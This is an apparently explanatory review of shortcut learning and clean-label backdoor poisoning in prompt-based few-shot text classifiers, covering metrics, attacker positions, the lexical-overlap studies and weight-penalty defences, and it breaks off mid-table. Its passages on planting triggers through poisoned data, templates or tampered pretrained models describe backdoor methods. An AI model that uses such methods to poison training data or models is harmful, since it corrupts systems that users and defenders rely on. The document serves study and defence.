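# Shortcut learning and clean-label backdoors in prompt-based few-shot text classification

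## How prompt-based classifiers work and what a clean-label backdoor is

Prompt-based text classification sorts texts into categories using a language model that was originally trained only to predict words. The user inserts each text into a short template containing a blank, and the word the model puts in the blank determines the category. Because the model has already learned a lot about which words fit where, a few dozen labelled examples, or none at all, can be enough for a usable classifier. But in such a small set of examples, an accidental feature of the texts may appear with one label every time, and nothing in the data shows that the pattern is accidental. Someone who supplies the data can also create such a pattern deliberately, without mislabelling any text.

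Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, set out the form that most work on this subject uses. They started from masked language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by guessing words hidden from text. A year later Liu (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, surveyed the wider family of methods under the name "prompt-based learning". Work on the approach has continued since large chat models appeared. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, fine-tuned a masked model of 0.4 billion parameters and found that reading the class from the model's guess for a blank matched or beat the usual method across a range of tasks, though they call their results preliminary.

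### From a filled blank to a class

The user chooses a prompt template and a set of label words. The template is fixed wording placed around the input, with a blank for the model to fill in. The probability of each label word in the blank stands for the probability of its class. Schick and Schütze call the template the "pattern" and the label words the "verbalizer", and many later papers keep their terms. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gives an example in which the input is the film review "No reason to watch it." The template adds "It was ___." after the review, and the label words are "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative.

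The model converts the whole string into a list of vectors, one for each position. It then multiplies the vector at the blank with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, which gives each word a raw score, or logit. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the vocabulary. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, write the last step in its general form, where *T(x)* is the input inside its template and *V_y* is the set of label words for class *y*:

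$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid T(x))$$

Suppose that the positive class has the label words "great" and "good", and the negative class "terrible" and "bad". For the review above, suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.04, "good" 0.06, "terrible" 0.22 and "bad" 0.18. The positive class gets 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 and the negative class 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40, so the classifier returns "negative". The remaining 0.50 of the probability goes to words that belong to neither class, such as "boring" or "over". Dividing each class's score by the total for the label words gives class probabilities that sum to 1, here 0.20 and 0.80. Schick and Schütze normalise over the labels in this way. Gao and colleagues use a single word per class and found no significant gain from using more.

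The choice of label words affects accuracy, even though training could in principle attach any word to any class. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 32 film-review sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset and varied only the label words. Accuracy was 92.7% with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Swapping the two words lowered accuracy to 83.2% and made the results vary far more from one draw of training examples to the next. Training on 32 examples evidently does not erase what the model learned earlier, which is why the method works and why small changes of wording can affect the results.

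### Three ways of using a few examples

In zero-shot use, the user writes a template and picks label words, but provides no labelled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In-context learning also leaves the weights unchanged, but places labelled examples in the prompt before the text to be classified. Prompt-based fine-tuning puts each labelled example into the template and updates the weights so that the correct label word becomes likely in the blank. A *K*-shot classifier uses *K* labelled examples per class, either in training or in the prompt, so a 16-shot classifier with two classes uses 32 examples.

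Gao and colleagues compared all three with ordinary fine-tuning, which discards the blank and trains a new output layer on top of the model. The table shows their results for SST-2 and for SNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The few-shot figures are averages over five random draws of 16 examples per class, except that the in-context prompts held 32 randomly chosen examples in all.

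| Method (RoBERTa-large) | Do the weights change? | SST-2 accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no | 83.6% | 49.5% |
| In-context learning | no | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16-shot | yes | 81.4% | 48.4% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, 16-shot | yes | 92.7% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, full training set | yes | 95.0% | 92.6% |

Prompt-based fine-tuning generally does better than ordinary fine-tuning in the 16-shot setting because it reuses the word vectors the model already has and adds no new parameters. For two classes, ordinary fine-tuning adds an output layer with 2,048 randomly initialised parameters to RoBERTa-large, and has only 32 examples to set them. However, ordinary fine-tuning did much better on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Gao and colleagues suggest that ungrammatical sentences are too different from the text on which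 the model first trained. Ordinary fine-tuning also did better on TREC, a set of questions to be sorted by type, when the template was hand-written. The results in the in-context row come from a model of moderate size, which the three researchers themselves think is too weak for the technique, so they don't show what much larger models do with examples in a prompt.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and clean labels

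Schick and Schütze open their paper by showing that a few examples can leave a task ambiguous. A restaurant review praising a pizza has one label, and a review complaining that better sushi is available for half the price has another. A third review calls the pizza average and not worth the money. It should get the first label if the labels record the kind of food, but the second if they record whether the writer mentions prices, and both rules fit the two labeled reviews. Schick and Schütze use this example to argue for describing the task in words, as a template does. A good template rules out many wrong readings but cannot rule out all of them.

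A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training examples but is not what the task is about. If all 16 positive reviews in a training set end with an exclamation mark and none of the negative ones does, the exclamation mark is a shortcut. A classifier that relies on it will look excellent until it has to classify a negative review that also ends with one. A backdoor is a planted shortcut that makes a model give a chosen label, called the target label, whenever a trigger is present. The model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing, and since 2023 researchers have also used the prompt template itself.

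Attackers can poison training data to tie the trigger to the target label, either with changed labels (dirty-label poisoning) or with every label left correct (clean-label poisoning). In the examples below, the target label is "positive" and a placeholder stands for the trigger.

| Kind of training example | Text | True class | Label in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A lousy film. | negative | negative |
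| Dirty-label | [trigger] A lousy film. | negative | positive |
| Clean-label | [trigger] A charming film. | positive | positive |

A person who checks the labels one by one will catch the dirty-label example and pass the clean-label one. But the clean-label example is less effective at teaching the model to rely on the trigger. Nothing in "a lousy film" supports the label "positive", so only the trigger can account for the dirty-label example's label, and training pushes the model to rely on it. "A charming film" is enough to predict "positive", so the model can fit the clean-label example without using the trigger. Xie and colleagues identify this as the inherent difficulty of clean-label attacks. The backdoor takes effect later, when someone puts the trigger into a negative review and the classifier labels it positive.

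How much is left for the trigger to explain should then depend on the text around it. Contrast is the gap between how strongly the trigger and the sample carrying it point to the target label. A trigger that already points strongly to "positive" has a large contrast with a mildly favourable review and a small one with an enthusiastic review. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that this gap causes clean-label shortcuts to form, which needs testing.

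Two established terms sound similar but mean something else. Contrastive learning is a training method that pulls the internal representations of related examples together and pushes those of unrelated examples apart. Contrast sets are test pairs in which a minimal edit to a text changes its correct label, and researchers use them to test whether a classifier responds to the edit.

### Measuring an attack

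Four percentages describe most experiments in this field, and each is easy to misread if the reader forgets what it is a percentage of. In an invented example, a 16-shot classifier has a backdoor whose target label is "positive", and the test set contains 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative.

Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If it labels 92 of 100 untouched reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. A successful backdoor barely changes this figure, so routine testing does not reveal it.

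Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. If the tester adds the trigger to the 50 negative reviews and the model classifies 45 of them as positive, the rate is 45/50, or 90%. The count must exclude positive reviews because they can inflate the rate. If the tester added the trigger to all 100 reviews and the model also classified 49 of the 50 positive ones as positive, the rate would be 94/100, but 49 of those 94 reviews were positive to begin with. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists the stricter count separately, as the label flip rate.

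Even the stricter count includes some errors that the backdoor didn't cause. A model with no backdoor might call 5 of the same 50 triggered reviews positive, either because it would misclassify them without the trigger too or because the added words changed how the text reads. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore subtract the clean model's rate, which here leaves 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points. They studied attacks that use a text's style or syntax as the trigger and concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates others had reported.

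The false trigger rate is the share of inputs that get the attacker's label from wording that only resembles the trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* after noticing that a backdoor tied to a whole sentence also responded to pieces of that sentence. In their film-review test, the full trigger sent 96% of inputs to the target label. Two shorter fragments, of a kind common in honest reviews, sent 94% and 93%, and a third sent 40%. To compute the rate on the invented test set, the tester adds a look-alike wording to the 50 negative reviews and counts how many turn positive. If three such wordings turn 12, 8 and 4 reviews positive, the individual rates are 24%, 16% and 8%, and their average is 16%. Yang and colleagues average over several plausible fragments, while Xie and colleagues average the three highest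 rates among their candidates. A high false trigger rate hurts ordinary users, but it also exposes the backdoor, so a capable attacker wants it low.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so the 100 test reviews do not count towards it. The invented classifier learned from 32 examples, 16 of them positive. If the attacker altered two of the positive examples, the poisoning rate is 2/32, or 6.25%, under the 2022 survey's definition, which uses the whole training set. Xie and colleagues count only the target class, which gives 2/16, or 12.5%. With 16 examples per class, altering a single example already gives a rate of about 3.1% by the first definition or 6.25% by the second. A poisoning rate of 1% must therefore refer to a much larger training set, even if the surrounding text discusses few-shot learning.

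### Who the attacker might be

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker controls. In its classification, a backdoor requires control both during training, to plant the association, and at the time of use, to put the trigger into an input. Control at the time of use is often easy to get, since anyone who can post a review can choose its words. An attacker can get control during training from three positions, and a result for one position does not carry over to the others.

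A data supplier controls the text of some training examples and possibly their labels, but not the model or its training. Clean-label poisoning matters most here because the user can inspect the data and may have had the labels checked. NIST defines the clean-label attacker as having no control over labels, but in attacks on prompt-based classifiers the attacker must at least see the labels to pick examples from the target class. Xie and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the user's data or model, but their method begins by training a clean model on the task's own training set, so their results apply better to a well-informed data supplier. A recent variant places the poisoned data in a public benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning on such a benchmark can both raise a model's score on it and plant a backdoor, with sentiment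 classification as one of three tasks.

A supplier of templates controls the wording around the inputs. Publishing a template would not be enough to plant a backdoor, because wording that is the same around every training example cannot predict any label. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who decides which template goes on which training examples, which requires control over part of the user's training process. To trigger the backdoor, this attacker must also influence the template at the time of use, which the operator normally chooses, not the review writer.

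A supplier of a pretrained model controls the weights before the user collects any examples. *UOR* (2023) describes a publisher who uploads a tampered-with model to a public repository and doesn't need to know how it will be used. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the supplier has more power and plants the backdoor using the full training set for the user's task, about 6,900 examples for SST-2, while the user has 16 per class and adjusts only the template. Yang and colleagues distinguish users who deploy the supplied model unchanged from those who first fine-tune it on clean data, because the backdoor has to survive the fine-tuning. This attacker gains little from labeling the poisoned examples correctly, because the user never sees them.

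Which of these routes an attacker can use also depends on how the user adapts the model. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by whether the user retrains all the weights, a small part of them or none. A zero-shot user has no training examples to poison, but still depends on the template and the model. With in-context learning, an attacker can poison the examples in the prompt. Which defences can work also depends on the route. Screening the training data cannot find a backdoor that came with the model, but checking incoming texts might. Restricting how far training can move the weights, as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does, can hinder only a backdoor introduced through that training.

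## 2021: fine-tuning on few examples teaches surface cues

A prompt-based classifier can learn a shortcut that nobody planted, because many ordinary datasets contain cues that correlate with a label. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) measured how much such classifiers rely on one of these cues, the words that two sentences share. The pretrained model relied on shared words least before fine-tuning, and relied on them more as the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning grew. This result counts against the common view that shortcuts come from having too few labels.

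### Shared words as a cue

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference. Each example is a premise sentence followed by a hypothesis sentence, and the label "entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. The premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors," but does not entail it. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get this pair wrong.

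McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named this rule the lexical-overlap heuristic. In the training set of MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs from several genres, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. A model might adopt the rule because it gives the right answer for 89% of the pairs it covers. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as when "I don't care" precedes "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second rule about negation and keeping the first.

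To test whether a model uses the heuristic, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS. It covers lexical overlap in general and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence templates that support the heuristic and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. This gave 30,000 pairs, each labeled entailment or non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, it did well on MNLI's test set but scored 0% on the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object.

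Utama and colleagues used HANS to test classifiers trained on MNLI. For SNLI, they used the Scramble Test from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). Its premises are comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", and each hypothesis either repeats the premise or swaps the man and the woman. For Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to tell whether two questions have the same meaning, they used PAWS. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced 108,463 pairs of texts that share most of their words. Some pairs have the same meaning and others don't, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on the datasets available at the time scored below 40% on PAWS. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised their accuracy to 85%, so the models could learn the distinction when the training data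 required it.

### More examples, more reliance on the cue

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per class. They placed a blank between the two sentences and, for the inference tasks, used "yes", "maybe" and "no" as label words. At each size they drew five random training sets and reported the median result. The largest MNLI training set had 1,536 examples, 512 for each of three classes, which is a tiny fraction of the full dataset.

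More examples raised scores on ordinary test data but lowered them on HANS, Scramble and PAWS. Between zero-shot use and fine-tuning on 512 examples per class, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MNLI and from 49.7% to 88.1% on SNLI, but fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS and from 64.7% to 50.1% on Scramble. QQP and PAWS are scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and so cannot be compared directly with accuracy. F1 rose from 35.4 to 82.1 on QQP and fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on PAWS.

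On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, accuracy reached 100% where word overlap predicts the correct label and fell below 10% where it predicts the wrong one, a gap that the HANS average does not show. By then the classifier was labeling nearly every pair with the same words "entailment". The MNLI score rose steadily, so a user who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

The zero-shot model did resist the cue, but only modestly. Utama and colleagues point out that it scored higher on HANS than on MNLI, but HANS has two possible answers and MNLI has three, so the scores have different baselines. Its 62.6% on HANS is only 12.6 points above the 50% that a constant answer would score. Fine-tuning therefore destroyed a partial, unreliable ability to tell such sentences apart.

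Utama and colleagues tested the finding in several ways, including checking whether longer training could explain it. If the number of passes through the data stays fixed, a larger training set also means more updates to the weights, and those extra updates might be the cause. So they held the data constant and varied the number of passes, from 10 to 50 with 32 examples per class and from one to nine with 512. In both cases, accuracy on the contradicting HANS pairs fell in the early passes and then levelled off. They also trained in batches of eight, so one pass through 1,536 MNLI examples takes 192 updates, as many as 16 passes through 96 examples. At an equal number of updates, the classifier trained on the smaller set still did better on HANS overall, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the amount of training.

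The wording of the template made little difference. With three automatically generated templates in place of the hand-written one, HANS accuracy started at 61% to 62% and ended between 52.7% and 56.0%. Smaller and older models started lower and also declined. RoBERTa-base fell from 58.1% to 49.9% on HANS, BERT-large from 55.4% to 50.0% and BERT-base from 55.9% to 50.1%. All of these are masked models with at most a few hundred million parameters. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) later reported the same pattern in the smallest models of another family, while the larger ones improved on HANS with more data.

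It is less certain how many examples a model needs to learn the shortcut. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with prompts, but used only 16 examples per class and averaged three runs. After training on MNLI, the model correctly labelled 98.7% of the HANS pairs where overlap predicts the right label and 7.4% of those where it predicts the wrong one. After training on SNLI, it scored 91.3% and 31.7%. In the MNLI runs, 48 examples were therefore enough for almost complete reliance on overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual decline that Utama and colleagues describe. The two teams took their settings from different earlier work, which may explain some of the difference. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but how quickly it grows with more examples probably depends on the set-up.

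It is also odd that 48 examples could teach this. MNLI's training set has about 393,000 pairs, so the 2,419 that McCoy and colleagues counted are well under 1% of it. At that rate, 512 examples per class should include about eight pairs that support the strict rule and one that contradicts it, and 16 examples per class will usually include neither. The classifier can hardly have learned the rule from pairs that fit it exactly. More likely, it learned that hypotheses that follow from a premise tend to share more words with it than other hypotheses do, and it extends that tendency to the extreme cases in HANS. Utama and colleagues did not test this explanation.

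### Do few labels cause shortcuts?

Researchers often blame the shortage of examples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, argue in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* that a small training set may contain no counterexample to a misleading rule, so that rule fits the data as well as the right one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) applies similar reasoning to examples placed in a prompt.

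Kavumba and colleagues started from the idea that a model trained on only a few examples has little opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) proposed few-shot learning as a way to avoid cues that annotators leave in the data, though they warned that a small sample might still contain some.

Both expectations can hold because they concern different kinds of cues. Some cues match the labels by chance in a small sample, and a larger sample shows that the match was accidental. Other cues come from how people wrote or collected the texts, so a larger sample contains them too and makes them easier to learn.

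Cues that match the labels by chance quickly become rarer as training examples are added. Suppose that a text can have any of 10,000 cues, such as a particular word or punctuation mark, and that each cue is present in half of all texts, independently of the label, the other texts and the other cues. With two classes and eight training examples, a given cue has a 1/2⁸ probability of being present in exactly the positive texts, and the same probability of being present in exactly the negative ones. Together that makes 1/128, so about 78 of the 10,000 cues can be expected to predict every training label by chance. Each additional example halves that expected number.

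| Training examples in total | Expected cues that match the labels perfectly | Expected cues that agree or disagree with the labels at least 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78 | 2,891 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 768 |
| 32 | almost 0 | 70 |
| 64 | almost 0 | 0.8 |

With 32 examples, the usual 16-shot set-up with two classes, perfect matches have practically disappeared, but about 70 cues still agree or disagree with the label at least three times out of four, which could be enough to influence a classifier. Doubling the data again removes nearly all of those too. Real text is messier because words occur together and most of them are rare. A word that occurs in only three texts of a balanced set has roughly a one in four chance of occurring in only one class, and larger samples keep bringing in new rare words, so the table describes common cues better than rare ones.

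Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out the corresponding mathematics for dataset biases. They picture a person who collects texts for a task with two labels in which a certain word, taken alone, should reveal nothing about the label. Whenever the word turns up in a text with the "wrong" label, the person throws the text away with probability *r* and draws another. Among the texts that remain and contain the word, the share with the "right" label is

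$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If *r* is 0, the share is one half and the word is uninformative. If *r* is 0.2, the share is 1/1.8, or about 56%. In 16 texts with the word, this bias would give about nine texts one label instead of eight, a difference smaller than the usual variation of about two either way. In 1,600 such texts, it would give 889 that label instead of 800, with a usual variation of only 20. The bias in the share is the same in both samples, but the noise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Collecting more data by the same procedure cannot remove the bias, and it gives a learner better evidence that the word predicts the label.

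Gardner and colleagues count more cues as false than most people would. They argue that no single word should decide the label in a task that requires understanding, not even "amazing" in a film review, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that a dataset cleared of single-word correlations can still contain misleading combinations of words, and that clearing every combination too would leave nothing to learn. They add that readers need defaults, such as taking "amazing" as praise, when there is little context. The word is useful for a working sentiment classifier, but Gardner and colleagues' mathematics still applies to any correlation that comes from how the data was collected.

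A training set can lack counterexamples for reasons other than its size, as a synthetic task by Gao, Zhang and their co-authors shows. Each of their 200 training examples contains two numbers and an answer that is two more than the first and two less than the second, so "add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both fit perfectly. After plain fine-tuning, the answers of a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters matched the first rule on 65.3% of the test cases where the rules give different answers, and the second on 34.7%. The researchers present the task as a model of scarce data, but the ambiguity comes from how they constructed the examples, since two million examples built the same way would also fit both rules.

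Kavumba and colleagues found some support for the division between chance and bias in COPA, a test in which a model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. They used an earlier split of the test questions, based on whether the answer choices alone reveal the correct answer. With 32 training examples in total, their classifier scored 77.7% on questions whose choices reveal the answer and 76.8% on the rest, which is no real difference. With 100 examples, the scores were 84.6% and 80.0%. The gap grew with more data, as expected if the model is learning a bias in the dataset, but it is small and based on only three runs.

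For cues that involve both the question and the answer, the same classifier already showed a large gap with only eight examples, scoring 83.0% on questions with cues and 55.7% on questions without them. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty rather than a shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues put a question in the group without cues if most of their models failed it when the words of the answers were shuffled, so that group may contain harder questions.

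Whether few labels cause shortcuts may depend on the kind of shortcut. The experiments by Utama and colleagues are evidence against the claim for a bias like word overlap in MNLI. They don't show whether models learn chance cues, because HANS tests only overlap and a chance cue differs from one draw of 16 examples to the next. The effect of chance cues would appear, if at all, as variation in results between the five training sets.

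A planted cue can fall on either side of this division. If an attacker supplies a steady share of a dataset and puts the trigger in a fixed proportion of target-class texts, the trigger is in effect a dataset bias, and collecting more data from the same source will strengthen it. If the attacker altered only a handful of texts, additional clean data will dilute them. A defender who hopes to remove a backdoor by collecting more labeled texts therefore has to know where those texts come from.

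### A penalty for moving the weights

Utama and colleagues treat the loss of HANS accuracy as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while learning a new task. The pretrained model could to some extent tell who did what to whom, and fine-tuning overwrote that ability. If they are right, keeping the weights near their pretrained values should preserve some of it.

They started from a method called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to a weight according to how much the weight matters for the original task. Estimating that importance requires samples of the original training data, and users of a pretrained model rarely have them. Utama and colleagues therefore followed *Recall and Learn* (2020) in a simplification that treats all weights alike. Their loss is

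$$L = \alpha L_{FT} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here *L_FT* is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label word a high probability. Each *θᵢ* is a current weight and *θᵢ** is its pretrained value. The sum is zero at the start of training, and moving a weight twice as far from its pretrained value quadruples its term in the sum. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and Utama and colleagues used 5,000. This kind of penalty is known as L2-SP when *α* does not change. *MAPS* (2025) uses later versions of it for models that turn images and instructions into actions.

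The factor *α* divides the loss between learning the task and staying put, and it changes during training. At step *t* it is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

with *k* = 0.01 and *t₀* at 60% of the total steps. In an invented run of 1,000 steps, *α* would be about 0.002 at the start, 0.5 at step 600 and 0.98 at the end. The multiplier in front of the sum, (1 − *α*)*λ*/2, would fall from about 2,494 to 1,250 and then to 45. For much of the run the model can hardly leave its starting point, and the task takes over only towards the end.

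The table gives the medians for RoBERTa-large with this penalty and with the alternatives Utama and colleagues tried. All rows except the first use 512 examples per class. QQP and PAWS scores are F1, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
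| With the weight penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Lowest 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| Lowest 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| Lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| New classifier head, no prompt | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

The penalty improved all three challenge scores, by 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on Scramble. It lowered the scores on MNLI by 1.6 points and on each of the other two datasets by about half a point. That is a good tradeoff for a method that needs no list of suspicious cues and no extra data. A defender against backdoors would also want a method that needs no such list, since the defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

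Most of the problem remained, however. Fine-tuning had lowered HANS accuracy by 7.8 points, and the penalty restored about two thirds of that, but it restored only a little over a third of the loss on PAWS and Scramble. Half of HANS supports the cue, so if the classifier still got every supporting pair right, its 60.2% average means it got only about 20% of the contradicting pairs right. The penalty helped most on the lexical-overlap pairs, where the zero-shot model had done best, and with medium-sized training sets of around 32 examples per class.

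The method also depends on the pretrained weights, because it can preserve only abilities that the model already has. Utama and colleagues studied only natural cues, so their results are a reason to try the method on planted cues but not yet evidence that it would work on them.

### Frozen layers and a new classifier head

Freezing layers is a cruder way to keep a model near its starting point. Utama and colleagues froze the word vectors and the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers, and trained the rest. Freezing 18 layers gave the best HANS score of any fine-tuned version, 61.6%, but MNLI accuracy dropped to 76.5%, and the Scramble score fell below that of unrestricted fine-tuning. Freezing 12 layers improved the PAWS score with almost no loss on QQP, but did not help on HANS.

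One reason may be that different cues take hold in different parts of a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, where a shortcut forms depends heavily on the dataset and the architecture, and it recommends choosing which layers to freeze case by case. A defender who doesn't know the cue can't make that choice. Neither a penalty on all the weights nor low-rank fine-tuning, which limits the rank of the weight change rather than its size, requires it.

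Standard fine-tuning, which replaces the blank with a newly initialised classifier head, did slightly worse. With 512 examples per class it scored 2.2 points lower than prompt-based fine-tuning on HANS, 2.8 lower on PAWS and 0.3 lower on Scramble, and was a little less accurate on the ordinary test data. With small training sets its results were unstable. The classifier guessed roughly at random until it had enough data to learn anything, and then began to label almost every overlapping pair "entailment". *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a later survey, concluded from early work of this sort that prompt-based fine-tuning harms robustness just as standard fine-tuning does. The direction of the effect is the same, but the prompt-based classifier still scored somewhat higher. Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to its better starting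 point, an advantage that further training erodes.

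## From 2022: do larger models and in-context examples remove the problem?

Utama and colleagues tested fairly small models trained on few examples. Later researchers used larger models and far more data, and moved the examples from the training set into the prompt. Larger models trained on full datasets generally rely less on word overlap. But a model can learn a misleading cue from examples in its prompt, and researchers disagree about whether larger models pick up such cues more often or less often.

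### Size and training time in fine-tuned models

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured how much a model relies on word overlap. Using test pairs whose two texts share most of their words, they took the model's accuracy on pairs where overlap points to the right label and subtracted its accuracy on pairs where overlap points to the wrong one. A gap of 100 points means that the model follows the cue every time, while a gap near zero means that the cue makes no difference to its accuracy.

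Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ELECTRA without prompts. The base versions have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 355 million. They trained each model on a full training set, such as MNLI's, and tested it after one pass through the data and after six. The table gives the median results over six runs, in per cent, on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

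| Model | Passes | MNLI accuracy | HANS, cue right | HANS, cue wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
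| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

(The last gap is the published figure. Subtracting the two columns gives 7.2.)

After one pass, RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of the contradicting pairs right and RoBERTa-base only 9.7%, although their MNLI scores differed by just 1.9 points. Ordinary test scores therefore showed little of the improvement, as they had shown little of the damage in 2021.

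A model can also have a small gap and still perform poorly. Between the first pass and the sixth, BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its average accuracy on the two halves of the test rose only from about 50% to 53%, barely better than guessing. It had largely stopped following the cue but had not learned the correct distinction. RoBERTa-large did learn it and reached 96%.

Paraphrase detection improved much less. The best model on PAWS, ELECTRA-large after six passes, scored 93.7% where overlap gives the right answer and 42.0% where it doesn't. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%, while always answering "no" would have scored about 72%, because only about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases. Larger models did not consistently do better on this task either. After six passes, the gap between the two kinds of pairs was slightly wider for RoBERTa-large (70.9 points) than for RoBERTa-base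 (68.2). On a third task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, the gap after one pass was 18.1 points for ELECTRA-large and 37.1 for ELECTRA-base, and five more passes changed almost nothing.

Longer training helped here, whereas Utama and colleagues found that more passes made a few-shot classifier worse on HANS. The likely reason is that the full MNLI training set contains the 261 exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted, while a few-shot sample contains hardly any. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from such rare examples. They report that RoBERTa-large improved on RoBERTa-base by 33.3% in predicting the words of unusual sentences, but by only 8.3% for common ones. That fits the explanation but doesn't show that the 261 pairs made the difference.

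If the explanation is right, a few-shot user gets less of the benefit. Model size may still help somewhat, since the larger models tested by Mosbach and colleagues improved on HANS with more few-shot data. A planted cue is a harder case because, if the attacker picks a rare trigger, even a large training set may contain no exceptions to it.

### Word overlap in chat models

Chat models can classify text without fine-tuning, and therefore without training on a biased dataset for the task. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on pairs from HANS, first with no examples and then with three demonstrations (labelled examples in the prompt) drawn at random from MNLI. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of these models on the lexical-overlap pairs.

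| Model | No examples, cue right | No examples, cue wrong | Three examples, cue right | Three examples, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
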